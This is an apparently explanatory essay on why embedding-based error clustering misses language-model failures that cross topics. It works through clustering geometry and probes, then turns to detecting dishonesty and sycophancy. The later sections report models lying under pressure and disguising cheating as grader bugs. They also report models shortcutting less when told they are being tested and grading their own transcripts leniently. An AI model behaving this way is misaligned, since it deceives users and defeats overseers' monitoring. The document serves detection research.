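# Model failures that embedding-based error clustering misses

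## How errors are clustered, and how the clusters are used to repair a model

Error clustering is a way to find out what a language model does badly. Developers collect answers that a person, a rule or another model has judged wrong, convert each one into a list of numbers called an embedding, and group embeddings that are close together. Ideally, each group contains one kind of failure, and the developers can write training examples to correct it. The method saves people from reading thousands of transcripts, and it can reveal weaknesses that nobody thought to test for.

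Error clustering assumes that errors of the same kind lie near one another in embedding space. This is reasonable for many weaknesses. For example, a model that knows little tax law will fail on questions about tax, which are similar in subject. But a failure mode is a set of errors that share a cause or pattern, and the cause may be unrelated to the subject. If the errors are spread across many subjects, the failure mode is a cross-topic failure, and it is much less clear whether error clustering can find it.

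In an invented example, a company runs a chat assistant and keeps a log of 10,000 graded conversations, of which 600 count as errors. In 120 of these, the assistant gave the wrong deadline for a tax form. In 90, it wrote code that calls functions a software library no longer contains. In 40, it gave a correct answer, the user objected without evidence, and the assistant dropped its answer and agreed. These errors are a form of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. They are spread over a dozen subjects, and six are about cooking. The other 350 errors are a mixture.

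### What an embedding measures

An embedding model takes in a text and returns a vector of fixed length, typically a few hundred to a few thousand numbers. Baidya (2026), in *Choosing a Text Embedding Model*, sets out the steps. A neural network first computes one vector for each token (a word or a piece of a word), adjusted for the words around it. The model then pools these into a single vector, often by averaging them. To compare two texts with vectors a and b, one usually takes the cosine of the angle between them:

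cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Averaging token vectors can obscure a capitulation. If the assistant gives in to the user in one sentence of a long conversation about stew, the tokens of that sentence are averaged with hundreds of tokens about wine, beef and simmering.

Which texts an embedding model places close together depends on how it was trained. Baidya points out that a model trained to place paraphrases close together will not necessarily place a question close to its correct answer, because the two use different words. Neither training on paraphrases nor training on question-answer pairs specifically rewards placing a capitulation about stew next to a capitulation about blood pressure. The vectors may still contain some trace of what the two capitulations have in common, but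 only as a by-product.

### Choosing what to embed

First, a grader, which can be a person, a rule or a model, decides which answers count as errors. The developer then chooses which text to embed for each error, and this choice probably has the most influence on which errors are grouped together. Suppose a user asks whether all the alcohol cooks off in a stew, the assistant correctly says that some remains, the user objects, and the assistant then agrees that it all cooks off.

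| Text to embed | In the stew conversation | Probable neighbors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt | The question about alcohol in a stew | Other cooking questions |
| Answer | The last message, agreeing with the user | Other claims about cooking, perhaps other apologies |
| Prompt and answer | Both of these | Other cooking conversations |
| Summary of the topic | "User asks about cooking with wine" | Other cooking conversations |
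| Grader's critique | "Dropped a correct claim when the user objected" | Other capitulations, if the critiques leave out the subject |

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude assistant, uses to sort conversations of all kinds, not only errors. A language model first summarizes each conversation by answering a fixed question, and the system embeds the summary. Asking about the conversation's topic produces different clusters from asking about the user's prompting style.

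In *PROBELLM*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) build a system specifically for errors. They argue that embeddings of the prompt alone tend to group by topic and so mix different mechanisms of error. They therefore have a language model describe the mismatch between the given answer and the correct one, and embed that description as one text with the problem. Because the text still includes the problem, its subject still affects the vector.

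*CRAFT* (Gupta, Wang and colleagues, 2026) embeds text that is further removed from the prompt. Each prompt in its data comes with a rubric, a list of explicit criteria such as citing the controlling statute. The finance data have 629 prompts and 10,806 criteria. For each criterion, a language model writes a short, context-free description of the ability needed to meet it, and *CRAFT* embeds only this description. One answer can therefore appear at several points in the embedding space, one for each criterion.

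### Reducing dimensions and finding groups

Many pipelines reduce the vectors to fewer dimensions before clustering. *Clustering*, a page in the user guide for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, explains that distances in spaces with very many dimensions become inflated and less useful for comparison. It suggests principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the data vary most. UMAP instead lays points out in fewer dimensions while keeping neighbors together as far as possible. Such reduction is also common outside language models. *Unveiling Hidden Clustering* (2026), a study of repeating radio bursts from space, used UMAP to project its data onto a plane and then clustered the projection. Both methods lose some information, which may well include a property that accounts for little of the variation among 600 errors.

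The simplest clustering procedure is k-means. The user fixes the number of clusters, k, in advance, and the algorithm picks k starting points, called centroids. It assigns every vector to the nearest centroid, moves each centroid to the average of its assigned vectors, and repeats until the centroids hardly move. This lowers the total squared distance from the vectors to their centroids, but the result depends on the starting points, so users often run it several times. Tamkin and colleagues scale k with the size of the dataset, sometimes to many thousands. *FLEx* (2026), a method for correcting errors with written explanations, uses an "elbow" rule, which stops adding clusters once another one makes the groups only slightly tighter. For any k, k-means puts every vector in a cluster, so it will group the stew conversation with cooking if the vectors mainly reflect topic.

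HDBSCAN, the usual example of density-based clustering, looks for crowded regions and can leave points ungrouped. According to the documentation of the hdbscan software library, the algorithm first finds each point's core distance, which is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbor (here k counts neighbors, not clusters). It then replaces the distance between two points with the largest of three numbers: their actual distance and their two core distances. For example, two errors 0.3 apart with core distances of 0.8 and 0.6 count as 0.8 apart. This moves isolated points further away and has little effect on crowded ones. Next, the algorithm links all the points into a tree by the shortest connections and cuts the longest links first, so the data break into smaller and smaller pieces. If a piece is below the minimum cluster size, the algorithm treats its points as having dropped out of the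 old cluster rather than as forming a new one. It keeps the clusters that persist over the widest range of distances and labels any point outside them −1, for noise.

The minimum cluster size is 5 by default, according to hdbscan's *API Reference*. A second setting, min_samples, controls how dense a region must be to form a cluster, and a higher value turns more points into noise. The hdbscan guide to these settings warns that min_samples defaults to the minimum cluster size, so a developer who raises only the minimum cluster size also makes the density requirement stricter. A developer who reads only the list of clusters never sees the cases that HDBSCAN leaves ungrouped. Huang and colleagues call the share of such cases the noise rate.

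### Naming the clusters

A cluster is only a set of vectors, so a language model is usually given a sample and asked to describe what the members have in common. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of privacy attacks on Clio, describes this step as giving the model a random sample from the cluster along with contrasting items from other clusters. Huang and colleagues choose the examples more deliberately. They take a few failures from the center of the cluster and others from its edge, and pair each edge case with the nearest question that the model being evaluated answered correctly, so that the description should include where the failure stops.

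Naming a cluster from a random sample of its errors can hide a minority. Suppose k-means puts the six cooking capitulations in a cluster with 74 other cooking errors. A random sample of ten will contain none of the six about 44% of the time, and when it does contain one, the name will probably be based on the other nine. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that a label may not describe every member of a cluster and may be too broad when the members are diverse.

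Some methods use a language model instead of embeddings to find patterns in failures. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) compares clustering with giving a language model all the failures and asking what they share. In *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026), a language model takes one failure at a time and either files it under an existing description or, if none fits, writes a new one. Its instructions are to sort by reusable mechanism, not by topic or wording. It could in principle group failures about stew and blood pressure together, if the record of each failure shows what went wrong.

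### One turn of a patching loop

A patching loop uses the clusters to decide what to train on. The developers collect and cluster errors, generate training data for each cluster, retrain the model, measure it again and repeat. CRAFT runs this loop once. Gupta and colleagues run the model on every prompt, and a second language model marks each rubric criterion as passed or failed. They embed descriptions of the abilities that the criteria test, group them with k-means, have a language model name the groups, and merge the groups into a tree that runs from narrow abilities to broad ones. The tree includes both passed and failed criteria, so every node has a pass rate, and a node with a low pass rate counts as a weakness.

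A node needs more than 30 criteria to be eligible as a repair target, which keeps out estimates based on a handful of cases. The search starts with a strict threshold for what counts as weak and relaxes it until it has enough nodes. Once it selects a node, it excludes everything above and below that node in the tree. For each target, a generator writes 40 new prompts from the node's description, some examples and the descriptions of neighboring nodes. A filter removes near-duplicates, and then a teacher model writes the answers. Gupta and colleagues then train the model under repair on about 1,000 examples and test it on benchmarks that they did not use in the diagnosis.

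Huang and colleagues differ in how they find errors and how they repair the model. They generate new test questions instead of waiting for errors to appear in a log. To broaden the search, they write some questions on topics unlike those already covered, while others are small variations on a known failure. They then repair the model by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers. The training data mixes failures with questions the model already answers correctly, so that it doesn't lose existing abilities.

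In the invented case, the first round of repair would very likely produce one batch of training data on tax deadlines and another on the outdated library. The developers would retrain the assistant and compare its pass rates on those two clusters before and after. If the capitulations never formed a cluster, the developers would neither create training data for them nor measure their pass rate separately. How the retraining would affect them is an empirical question.

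### Three conditions for being found

For error clustering to find a failure mode, three things have to hold:

1. The grader marks its instances as errors.
2. The vector carries the property that makes them errors.
3. Enough of the instances lie close together.

The first condition is easy to overlook because it comes before any clustering. Gupta and colleagues note that every score in their tree depends on the judge's decisions. Huang and colleagues restrict their system to questions with a verifiable answer, which makes grading more reliable but leaves out conduct that has no reference answer. If the company graded responses by users' thumbs up or down, many of the 40 capitulations might be missing from the error log, since the users got the agreement they wanted.

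The second can fail in more than one place. The summary may omit the capitulation, the embedding model may give it little weight, or dimensionality reduction may discard it. The property may also be invisible in any single conversation, for instance when an assistant gives different answers to different kinds of people and each answer looks acceptable by itself.

The third depends on both how many failures there are and how close together they lie. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for rare behavior, such as a single case of extreme misuse. Forty capitulations are not that rare, and if they lay close together, they would clear every size threshold mentioned so far. How many are enough in practice depends on the size and separation of the surrounding groups. The design of the pipeline can also rule out a cluster in advance. When a dataset comes with category labels, CRAFT uses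 them as the top levels of its tree and clusters separately inside each category. If the company did this with subject labels, the capitulations could not form a single cluster, however good the vectors were.

Huang and colleagues define a failure mode in two ways. In the main text, they define it as a pattern in "how the model fails rather than merely what the input is about". In the appendix, where they prove that local search will confirm a failure mode, they define it as a contiguous region of semantic space in which failures are frequent. The capitulations meet the first definition, but they meet the second only if something has already brought their vectors together.

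The conditions call for different remedies. A smaller minimum cluster size can help only with the third, and a better critique can help mainly with the second. Neither helps with an error that the grader approved.

### Three families of discovery

Error clustering is a form of representation-based discovery, which uses the geometry of text embeddings to look for failures. It works on existing texts and requires no hypothesis about what is wrong.

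Behavior-based discovery means looking for failures by varying inputs, questioning the model or comparing its behavior across conditions. A tester could look for capitulation by asking the assistant the same questions on many subjects, with and without an objection from the user, and counting how often the answer changes.

Internals-based discovery examines the weights of the model under study (the numbers fixed by training) or its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text). This requires access that outsiders often lack.

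Some methods combine features of two families. *FLEx* clusters errors with k-means, but it uses activations from the final layer of the model that made the errors instead of vectors from a separate embedding model. *FailureScope* (2026) also clusters, but it represents each test item by its outcome signature, meaning which models pass and which fail it, instead of by its text. Two items about unrelated subjects can then be close together because the same models fail both. This method needs results from many models on the same items, which a single assistant's log does not contain.

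## What the geometry of embeddings predicts about scattered failures

A behavior can shift the embedding of every example it appears in and still produce no cluster, because clustering methods compare embeddings by overall distance and a small shift adds little to that distance. The shift's effect on clustering depends on its size and on how many of the errors share it.

### A model of one error

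Suppose that the embedding of an error is the sum of three parts:

x = t + b·u + e

The vector t is the center of the error's topic, such as the average embedding of all errors about tax. The unit vector u points in the direction in which some behavior, here dishonesty, shifts an embedding. The number b is the size of that shift, which is zero for an ordinary error. The noise term e covers everything else about the text.

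Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, use a linear model of this kind for documents. They want to compare documents by topic, so they treat source and language as the nuisance. When they pooled US senators' tweets with summaries of congressional bills and ran k-means, some clusters held mostly tweets and others mostly bills, because differences between the sources dominated the distances. A developer looking for dishonesty would instead treat topic as the nuisance.

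The model assumes that dishonesty shifts an error's vector in the same direction whatever the topic, which makes dishonest errors easier to cluster. If dishonesty about tax and dishonesty about cooking shifted vectors in unrelated directions, the dishonest errors would have even less in common.

### What k-means gains from a split

k-means tries to minimize the mean squared distance between vectors and their centroids. Take a set of vectors made up of two groups, with shares p and 1 − p, whose means lie a distance d apart. The mean of the whole set lies on the line between them, at distance (1 − p)d from the first group's mean and pd from the second's. Giving each group its own centroid therefore lowers the mean squared distance by

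p·(1 − p)²d² + (1 − p)·p²d² = p(1 − p)d²

The factor p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25, when the groups are equal in size, and it shrinks toward zero as one of them becomes rare. The gain is also proportional to the square of the distance, so halving the distance cuts the gain to a quarter. The gain is therefore especially small for a rare behavior with a small offset.

In an invented example, a company has 1,000 recorded errors, 25 on each of 40 topics. In 80 of them, two per topic, the assistant was dishonest, for instance by claiming to have checked a source that it never opened. Dishonesty shifts an answer's vector by 0.2. Half the topics are technical and half are household, and the mean vectors of these two groups are 0.8 apart. Half of the answers in each topic are bulleted lists, which also shifts their vectors by 0.2.

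| Split | Shares | Distance | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical or household topics | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.1600 |
| Lists or running prose | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.0100 |
| Dishonest or ordinary errors | 0.08 and 0.92 | 0.2 | 0.0029 |

Splitting by topic gains about 54 times as much as splitting by dishonesty. To match that gain, dishonesty would have to shift a vector by about 1.47, nearly twice the distance between the two halves of the topics. List formatting shifts a vector as far as dishonesty does, but splitting by it gains more than three times as much because list formatting is more common.

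So with two clusters, k-means will divide the log by topic. With 40, it will probably come close to one cluster per topic, if the topics are distinct enough. Each cluster would be 8% dishonest, the same as the whole log, so none would stand out.

### What density-based clustering does with the same errors

Density-based clustering also depends on which vectors are near each other, even though it doesn't minimize a total. Leaving noise aside, a dishonest tax error is 0.2 from the ordinary tax errors but typically 0.8 or more from a dishonest cooking error, because the same shift applies to both dishonest errors and leaves the distance between their topics unchanged. Noise adds about the same amount to each distance on average. HDBSCAN links near points before distant ones, so it will usually join the dishonest tax errors to the other tax errors long before it joins them to dishonest errors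 in other topics. By the time a group contains all 80 dishonest errors, it also contains nearly all the other errors.

They cannot form a cluster inside a topic either. If the minimum cluster size is 10, a group of two is far too small.

The dishonest errors would be easier to find if they were concentrated in one topic, even if the behavior and its offset stayed the same. Suppose all 80 were about tax, alongside 20 ordinary tax errors. The 80 would clear the size threshold and could form their own cluster. Even if they didn't, a cluster formed purely by topic would be 80% dishonest, and anyone who read ten examples from it would very likely notice.

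### What a probe can do with the same vectors

A probe is a simple classifier trained on labeled vectors to detect one property. Suppose the noise along u has a standard deviation of 0.05 and the topics do not differ along u. Then the vectors' components along u are centered on 0 for ordinary errors and 0.2 for dishonest ones.

The usual measure of such a score is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen dishonest error scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. If the noise is normally distributed, the difference between a dishonest error's score and an ordinary error's score has mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.05√2, so the AUC is Φ(0.2 / (0.05√2)), or about 0.998, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A cutoff at 0.1 would catch about 78 of the 80 dishonest errors and wrongly flag about 21 of the other 920.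 These figures assume the probe has found u exactly, and a probe trained on a handful of labels would find it only roughly and do worse.

A probe can detect these failures almost perfectly, even though k-means finds no cluster of them in the same vectors. k-means adds up squared distances over all directions, and most of that total comes from differences in topic. The probe is trained on labels, so it can find the one direction that separates failures from successes and ignore the others.

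In the invented example, the dishonest errors are hard to find without labels mainly because of the topics, not because the signal is too faint. *Can semi-supervised learning use all the data effectively?* (Țifrea, Yüce and colleagues, 2023) compares learning with and without labels for two equally common groups with spherical noise. Let s be half the distance between the group means, in units of the noise. When s is below 1, the error that better training could remove is proportional to 1/s for labeled data and 1/s³ for unlabeled data. One labeled example is then worth about 1/s² unlabeled ones, or a hundred when s is 0.1. When s is above 1, both kinds of data give the same rate for estimating the group means. In the example s is 2, so by this standard the dishonest errors are well separated. But the theorem assumes that the two groups are the only structure in the data, and the example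 also has topics. Labels help here mainly by identifying which of several structures to look for.

### Absent information and ungrouped information

When a known failure does not appear among the clusters, either the embeddings do not encode it or the algorithm grouped them by something else. A developer can tell these apart by labeling some instances of the failure and training a linear probe on their embeddings. If the probe fails on errors it has not seen, the failure is probably either missing from the embeddings or encoded in a form that a linear probe cannot detect. The developer then needs to embed a different text, use a different embedding model, or use information outside the text, as with failures that no single text reveals. If the probe succeeds, the embeddings do encode the failure, and grouping them differently might help.

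A successful probe also needs checking. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) shows that probes give some weight to features other than the intended concept, even in a setup designed to favor learning that concept alone. A probe for dishonesty may have learned that dishonest answers in the training set were longer, or that many were about medicine. Testing the probe on topics left out of training guards against reliance on topic.

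*When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (Kiepura, Ash and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case in which embeddings contained information that clustering didn't group by, though the information was a document's source rather than dishonesty. In embeddings from MiniLM, a small model, a linear probe identified which of three sources a US Supreme Court summary came from with an AUC of 0.986. But the k-means clusters barely matched the sources, scoring 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

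The same problem arises inside language models. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues ended each prompt about a movie review with one of two random words, "Banana" or "Shed". They applied k-means and principal component analysis to the activations of a 70-billion-parameter model. Both methods largely separated positive from negative reviews when the prompts lacked the extra words. Adding the words reduced accuracy on the reviews to chance, and the methods separated the prompts by word instead. A plot of the activations still showed positive and negative reviews separating, though less prominently. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) likewise describes unsupervised probes as often finding the most salient features of a dataset.

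Farquhar and colleagues also prove a theorem about contrast-consistent search, a method that looks for a model's knowledge by requiring the probabilities of a statement and its negation to sum to one. For any yes-or-no property of the questions, however arbitrary, some probe satisfies that requirement perfectly. The theorem does not show that training will find such a probe, so experiments were still needed. The words inserted in those experiments were artificial and probably easier to separate than most features of real data.

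### Three remedies and their costs

Once every topic has its own cluster, any additional clusters must split topics. Separating a topic's two dishonest errors from the other 23 lowers the mean squared distance within that topic by 0.0029. Splitting the topic into two equal subtopics, such as tax deadlines and tax deductions, lowers it by the same amount if the subtopics are only about 0.11 apart, and by nearly eight times as much if they are 0.3 apart. K-means would therefore usually separate the subtopics first.

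Even if the clustering worked perfectly, it would produce 80 clusters, 40 of them containing two dishonest errors each, and someone would have to notice that those 40 belong together. A language model could do this by comparing the cluster descriptions, but only if a cluster of two dishonest errors about tax, for example, had been described by the dishonesty instead of the tax.

The hdbscan guide to choosing settings recommends setting the minimum cluster size to the smallest group that the user wants to count as a cluster. For two dishonest errors per topic, that minimum is 2, and at that size accidental groupings become common. If points lie at random on a plane, about 62% of them belong to a pair in which each is the other's nearest neighbor. At that rate, the 23 ordinary errors in a topic would include about seven such pairs, all candidates for a cluster, compared with one dishonest pair.

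In the R version of HDBSCAN, documented as *hdbscan*, the same setting also smooths the density estimate, so lowering it makes the estimate rougher. *Pruning nearest neighbor cluster trees* (2011) explains that in a limited sample, two large regions joined by a thin bridge of points can easily look like separate clusters. Its pruning step removes these false splits, but strong pruning also tends to remove small real groups. Lowering the setting would at best group the dishonest errors into 40 separate pairs, as would using more clusters.

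**Removing topic directions** is the only one of the three that could bring all 80 errors together. Fan and colleagues use a method called LEACE, which changes the vectors as little as possible while removing all linear correlation with a given set of labels. If the labels are topics, every topic ends up with the same mean. For 40 topics, this removes at most 39 directions. If dishonesty is equally common in every topic and its direction is unrelated to topic, the offset of 0.2 remains and the 80 errors share a single center.

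Removing a feature from embeddings can greatly change the distances between them. When Fan and colleagues removed language from multilingual embeddings, the share of documents whose nearest neighbor was their counterpart in another language rose from 0.18 to 0.83 in one setting. They found no loss on unrelated benchmarks, but they removed only a few directions. Kiepura and colleagues removed roughly 20 or more and saw small losses, between 0.006 and 0.020 on a scale from 0 to 1, on legal retrieval tasks not used in the fitting. Removing 40 topics is closer to what Kiepura and colleagues did.

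LEACE needs topic labels, but a developer could use the first round of clusters as substitutes, remove the information that predicts them, and cluster again. Kiepura and colleagues tested this idea on language and source. For Swiss court summaries in three languages, clusters worked exactly as well as true labels. For the Supreme Court summaries embedded with MiniLM, the clusters did not follow the source, so using them as labels removed little of the source information. Removing the directions of greatest variance requires no labels, but it discards whatever those directions contain.

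Some topic information will also remain. After LEACE with true labels, a linear probe identified the language of the Swiss summaries with an AUC of only 0.577, but a small neural network reached 0.923. The language groups had the same mean but evidently still differed in shape, which could in principle affect density-based clustering.

If dishonesty is more common in some topics than in others, the topic means differ partly along u, and removing topic can also remove some of the dishonesty signal. The next most prominent property then dominates instead, which in the invented example is list formatting. A developer could remove that too and keep going, but with a growing risk of erasing the behavior before recognizing it. None of these experiments looked for misbehavior, so how well removal works for finding it has yet to be measured.

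### What the impossibility theorem adds

The best-known theoretical result on clustering is from Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*. It concerns any procedure that takes the distances between points and returns a partition, meaning a division into groups that do not overlap. Three requirements seem reasonable:

- Scale invariance: multiplying every distance by the same positive number does not change the result.
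- Richness: every possible partition is the result for some set of distances.
- Consistency: moving points closer together within groups, and further apart between groups, does not change the result.

Kleinberg proved that no clustering procedure satisfies all three properties. This does not mean that clustering cannot work, though the theorem is sometimes read that way. The theorem has no bearing on whether an embedding carries information about dishonesty or whether topic will dominate. It also depends on the procedure being free to choose the number of groups. *A Uniqueness Theorem for Clustering* (2012) removes the conflict by replacing richness with a version for a fixed number of groups. Running k-means with a chosen k already gives up richness, so Kleinberg's theorem does not explain why the 80 errors stay hidden. At most, it is a reason not to expect one clustering method to suit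 every purpose.

Hierarchical clustering also avoids the conflict. *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance* (Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues, 2026) proves that infinitely many methods satisfy close equivalents of the three requirements if the output is a tree of nested clusters. Many of these methods are incompatible with one another, but they all keep clusters that are sufficiently well separated.

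A hierarchy can miss failures that cross topics, because any two of its clusters must either be nested or have no members in common. The cluster of all tax errors and the cluster of all dishonest errors share two members, and neither contains the other. A hierarchy that contains the tax cluster therefore cannot contain the dishonesty cluster, regardless of the algorithm or the quality of the vectors. If the topics are separated well enough that one of Kuroda and colleagues' methods must keep the topic clusters, that method must leave out the dishonesty cluster. An ordinary partition cannot contain both clusters either. To show both groupings, a developer needs clusters that can overlap, or two clusterings made from different vectors.

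### How far apart groups must be

Other theorems establish how far apart groups must be before any method can recover them. They usually assume a Gaussian mixture, in which each group is a cloud of normally distributed points around its own center. *The low-degree sample complexity of clustering Gaussian mixtures* (Carpentier and Verzelen, 2026) summarizes the known thresholds for n points in D dimensions and K groups of similar size, with equal noise in every direction. With unlimited computing time, recovery is possible once the squared separation, in units of the noise variance, is large compared with the greater of √(DK log K / n) and log K.

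Practical algorithms seem to need more. When n is at most DK, the corresponding threshold is the smaller of √D and √(DK²/n), but never less than 1. *Computation-information gap in high-dimensional clustering* (2024) gives evidence for such a gap when there are at least as many dimensions as points, by proving that a large family of methods that amount to low-degree polynomials in the data fails below the threshold. Such polynomials match the best known fast algorithms on many problems, but the proof does not rule out a better fast algorithm.

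To apply these formulas, we can treat the invented example as 80 groups, one ordinary and one dishonest for each topic. If the vectors have 384 dimensions with noise of 0.05 in each, the squared separation between a topic's two groups is (0.2/0.05)² = 16. The threshold is then about 12 with unlimited computing and about 20 for practical algorithms. The formulas omit constants and logarithmic factors, so 16 could fall on either side of both thresholds. They also assume groups of similar size, but each topic's groups have 23 and 2 members. Still, the calculation shows that an offset of four standard deviations separates groups much less easily in high dimensions than it appears to on a single axis.

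Some of the limits depend on how many of the embedding's coordinates differ between the groups. *Phase Transitions for High Dimensional Clustering and Related Problems* (2015) maps a region in which useful coordinates are too rare and too weak for any method to succeed. *Minimax Theory for High-dimensional Gaussian Mixtures with Sparse Mean Separation* (Azizyan, Singh and Wasserman, 2013) shows that if only a few coordinates separate two groups, the amount of data needed depends on the number of those coordinates, not the total. That would help if dishonesty affected only a handful of an embedding's coordinates, but nothing in how embedding models are trained requires this, and the shift may well be spread over hundreds.

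All of these thresholds concern recovering the groups that generated the data. In the invented example, a method that met them could recover all 80 groups correctly and still leave the dishonest errors in 40 separate pairs.

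## Why one text may not show dishonesty, sycophancy or a hidden goal

The calculation with 80 dishonest errors depends on dishonesty shifting an embedding. Suppose an assistant writes "The form is due on April 30" when the form is due on April 15. It may have the date wrong, or it may have the right date and give a false one anyway. The words are the same in both cases, so the embedding is the same and the shift is zero.

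A method that uses only the text cannot tell a lie from a mistake when both are worded the same way. If the same false sentence appears 100 times in a log, 70 times as a mistake and 30 times as a lie, any rule that uses only the sentence will get at least 30 of the 100 wrong, because it has to give them all the same label. A better embedding model or more labeled examples would not change that, because telling the lies from the mistakes requires evidence beyond the sentence itself.

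### Dishonesty as a mismatch between statement and belief

For dishonesty, the second piece of evidence is what the model says when nothing pushes it to lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from what the model believes, with the intent that someone accept it as true. In an honest mistake, the statement matches the belief, but the belief is false. Researchers disagree about whether language models believe anything, so MASK uses a working definition. A model's belief is the answer it gives to a factual question when it is under no pressure, provided that it answers consistently when asked again and when asked related questions.

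MASK has 1,500 examples. Each concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. Human contributors wrote the pressure prompts, which describe realistic situations where a false answer would be useful, for instance in a grant proposal or a press statement. The test has four steps:

1. The model responds to the pressure prompt.
2. In separate conversations, the model answers a neutral question about the proposition three times. If the proposition is a yes-or-no matter, it also answers two related questions.
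3. A judge model reads each response and notes which answer to the proposition it commits to, if any.
4. A program compares the notes. If the pressured answer contradicts a consistent belief, the example counts as a lie.

Evasive responses and inconsistent beliefs do not count as lies. Ren and colleagues labeled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time.

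Among ten prominent models in the 2025 results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, in 26.6% of examples, and Grok 2 most often, in 63.0%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but were less honest (−0.60), so a developer who checked only accuracy would have seen steady improvement. The lies were spread fairly evenly across the benchmark's six scenario types.

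Newer results are generally better but uneven. Scale Labs' *MASK*, a leaderboard based on 500 unpublished examples, lists honesty scores from about 42% to 96%. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, which summarizes figures Anthropic published in April 2026, gives 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3% for Opus 4.6. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reported a lower rate for that model than for the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* previews a project that ran the test on seven newer models. Most fit the earlier pattern, in which models with more computing power tend to be less honest, but two were much more honest than the pattern predicts.

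The honesty score is one minus the share of lies, so a model can raise it by evading questions or having no stable beliefs. Scale Labs puts such responses at roughly 25% to 35% of the total. In the 2025 results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would score 73.4%, although no model was openly honest in more than 46% of examples.

One objection to calling these answers lies comes from a reader of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN 49 Superintelligence Strategy*, which presented MASK. The reader commented that capable models may simply be better at taking on whatever role a prompt implies. The objection has some force, because MASK builds the intent to mislead into its scenarios and does not test for it separately. Ren and colleagues did question GPT-4o afterwards, with prompts meant to take it out of its role, and its own account agreed with the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases. But a model that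 had only been playing a role would also admit afterwards that its statements were false. MASK therefore gives good evidence that models' statements contradict their beliefs, but weaker evidence that they intend to deceive.

A log often contains more than the false sentence. In 27% of the leaderboard's examples, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) supplies the facts and encourages the model to tell the user something else. A reader can see the mismatch by comparing the prompt with the answer, and MASK includes no belief questions for these cases. Visible reasoning can also reveal a lie. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 sometimes followed a system prompt and wrote that the moon landing was fake, after noting in its reasoning that the claim was false. An embedding might reflect this, but only if the embedded text includes the reasoning.

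However, such cues are not dependable. Anthropic also ranks Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what its reasoning contains. A model's account of its own work can also sound honest when it isn't. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick and tentative test in which the author skimmed programming runs that a grader had flagged as cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 had claimed to use slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, and the difference was material, but what it wrote made the flags look like bugs in the grader. The evidence was all in the record, but finding it required comparing the claim with the code.

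Detectors that use more than the text do not fully solve the problem either. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a comparison of four lie detectors: a judge that reads the model's reasoning, a classifier based on the probabilities the model gives to its own words, and two probes on its activations. When prompts induced the lying, all four worked better on more capable models. The classifier and the probes did much worse on 13 models whose dishonesty came from training. The researchers had verified what those 13 models believed, a check that earlier models of this kind often fail. Without that check, we can't tell whether a detector that flags nothing has missed a lie or has correctly found none.

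### Sycophancy as a difference between matched prompts

In another invented case, a user writes, "I think standing desks prevent back pain. Do they?" and the assistant says that they do. It might have said so to anyone, or it might be agreeing because the user already thinks so. To find out, a tester has to ask the same question as a user who holds the opposite view, keeping everything else the same. Sycophancy about a claim is then

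P(endorse | user favors the claim) − P(endorse | user opposes the claim)

If the assistant endorses the claim in 80% of runs when the user favors it and in 30% when the user opposes it, the difference is 0.5. With 100 runs on each side, the standard error is about 0.06, so chance is not a plausible explanation. In at least 50 of the 80 runs where the assistant agreed with a user who favored the claim, it would not have endorsed the claim if the user had opposed it. The 80 answers may still read exactly alike. Smaller differences take more runs to detect. When endorsement rates are near one half, about 800 runs on each side are needed for a difference of 0.05 to be two standard errors from zero.

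The measure is separate from accuracy. An assistant that endorses a false claim 80% of the time, whoever is asking, is often wrong but has a sycophancy of zero. Some differences are legitimate. If the prompt introduces the opposing user as a spine surgeon, that user's opinion is evidence, and a sensible assistant might give it some weight. The two prompts should therefore differ only in the user's stance.

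Anthropic uses the same design to measure a related bias. It has Claude grade transcripts of unacceptable behavior, telling it in one condition that Claude produced the transcript and in the other that a different company's model did. Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts more leniently when told they were Claude's, by an average of 0.1 points out of 10. Nobody could see a shift that small in a single grade, but it is visible in the average because the transcripts are identical in both conditions.

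A single line of context can have a much larger effect. In one environment, peralice added a sentence to the prompt saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Fable 5.2 then took an illegitimate shortcut in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. Like sycophancy toward a user, this behavior depends on who the model seems to be dealing with, so a log from one condition does not show what happens in the other.

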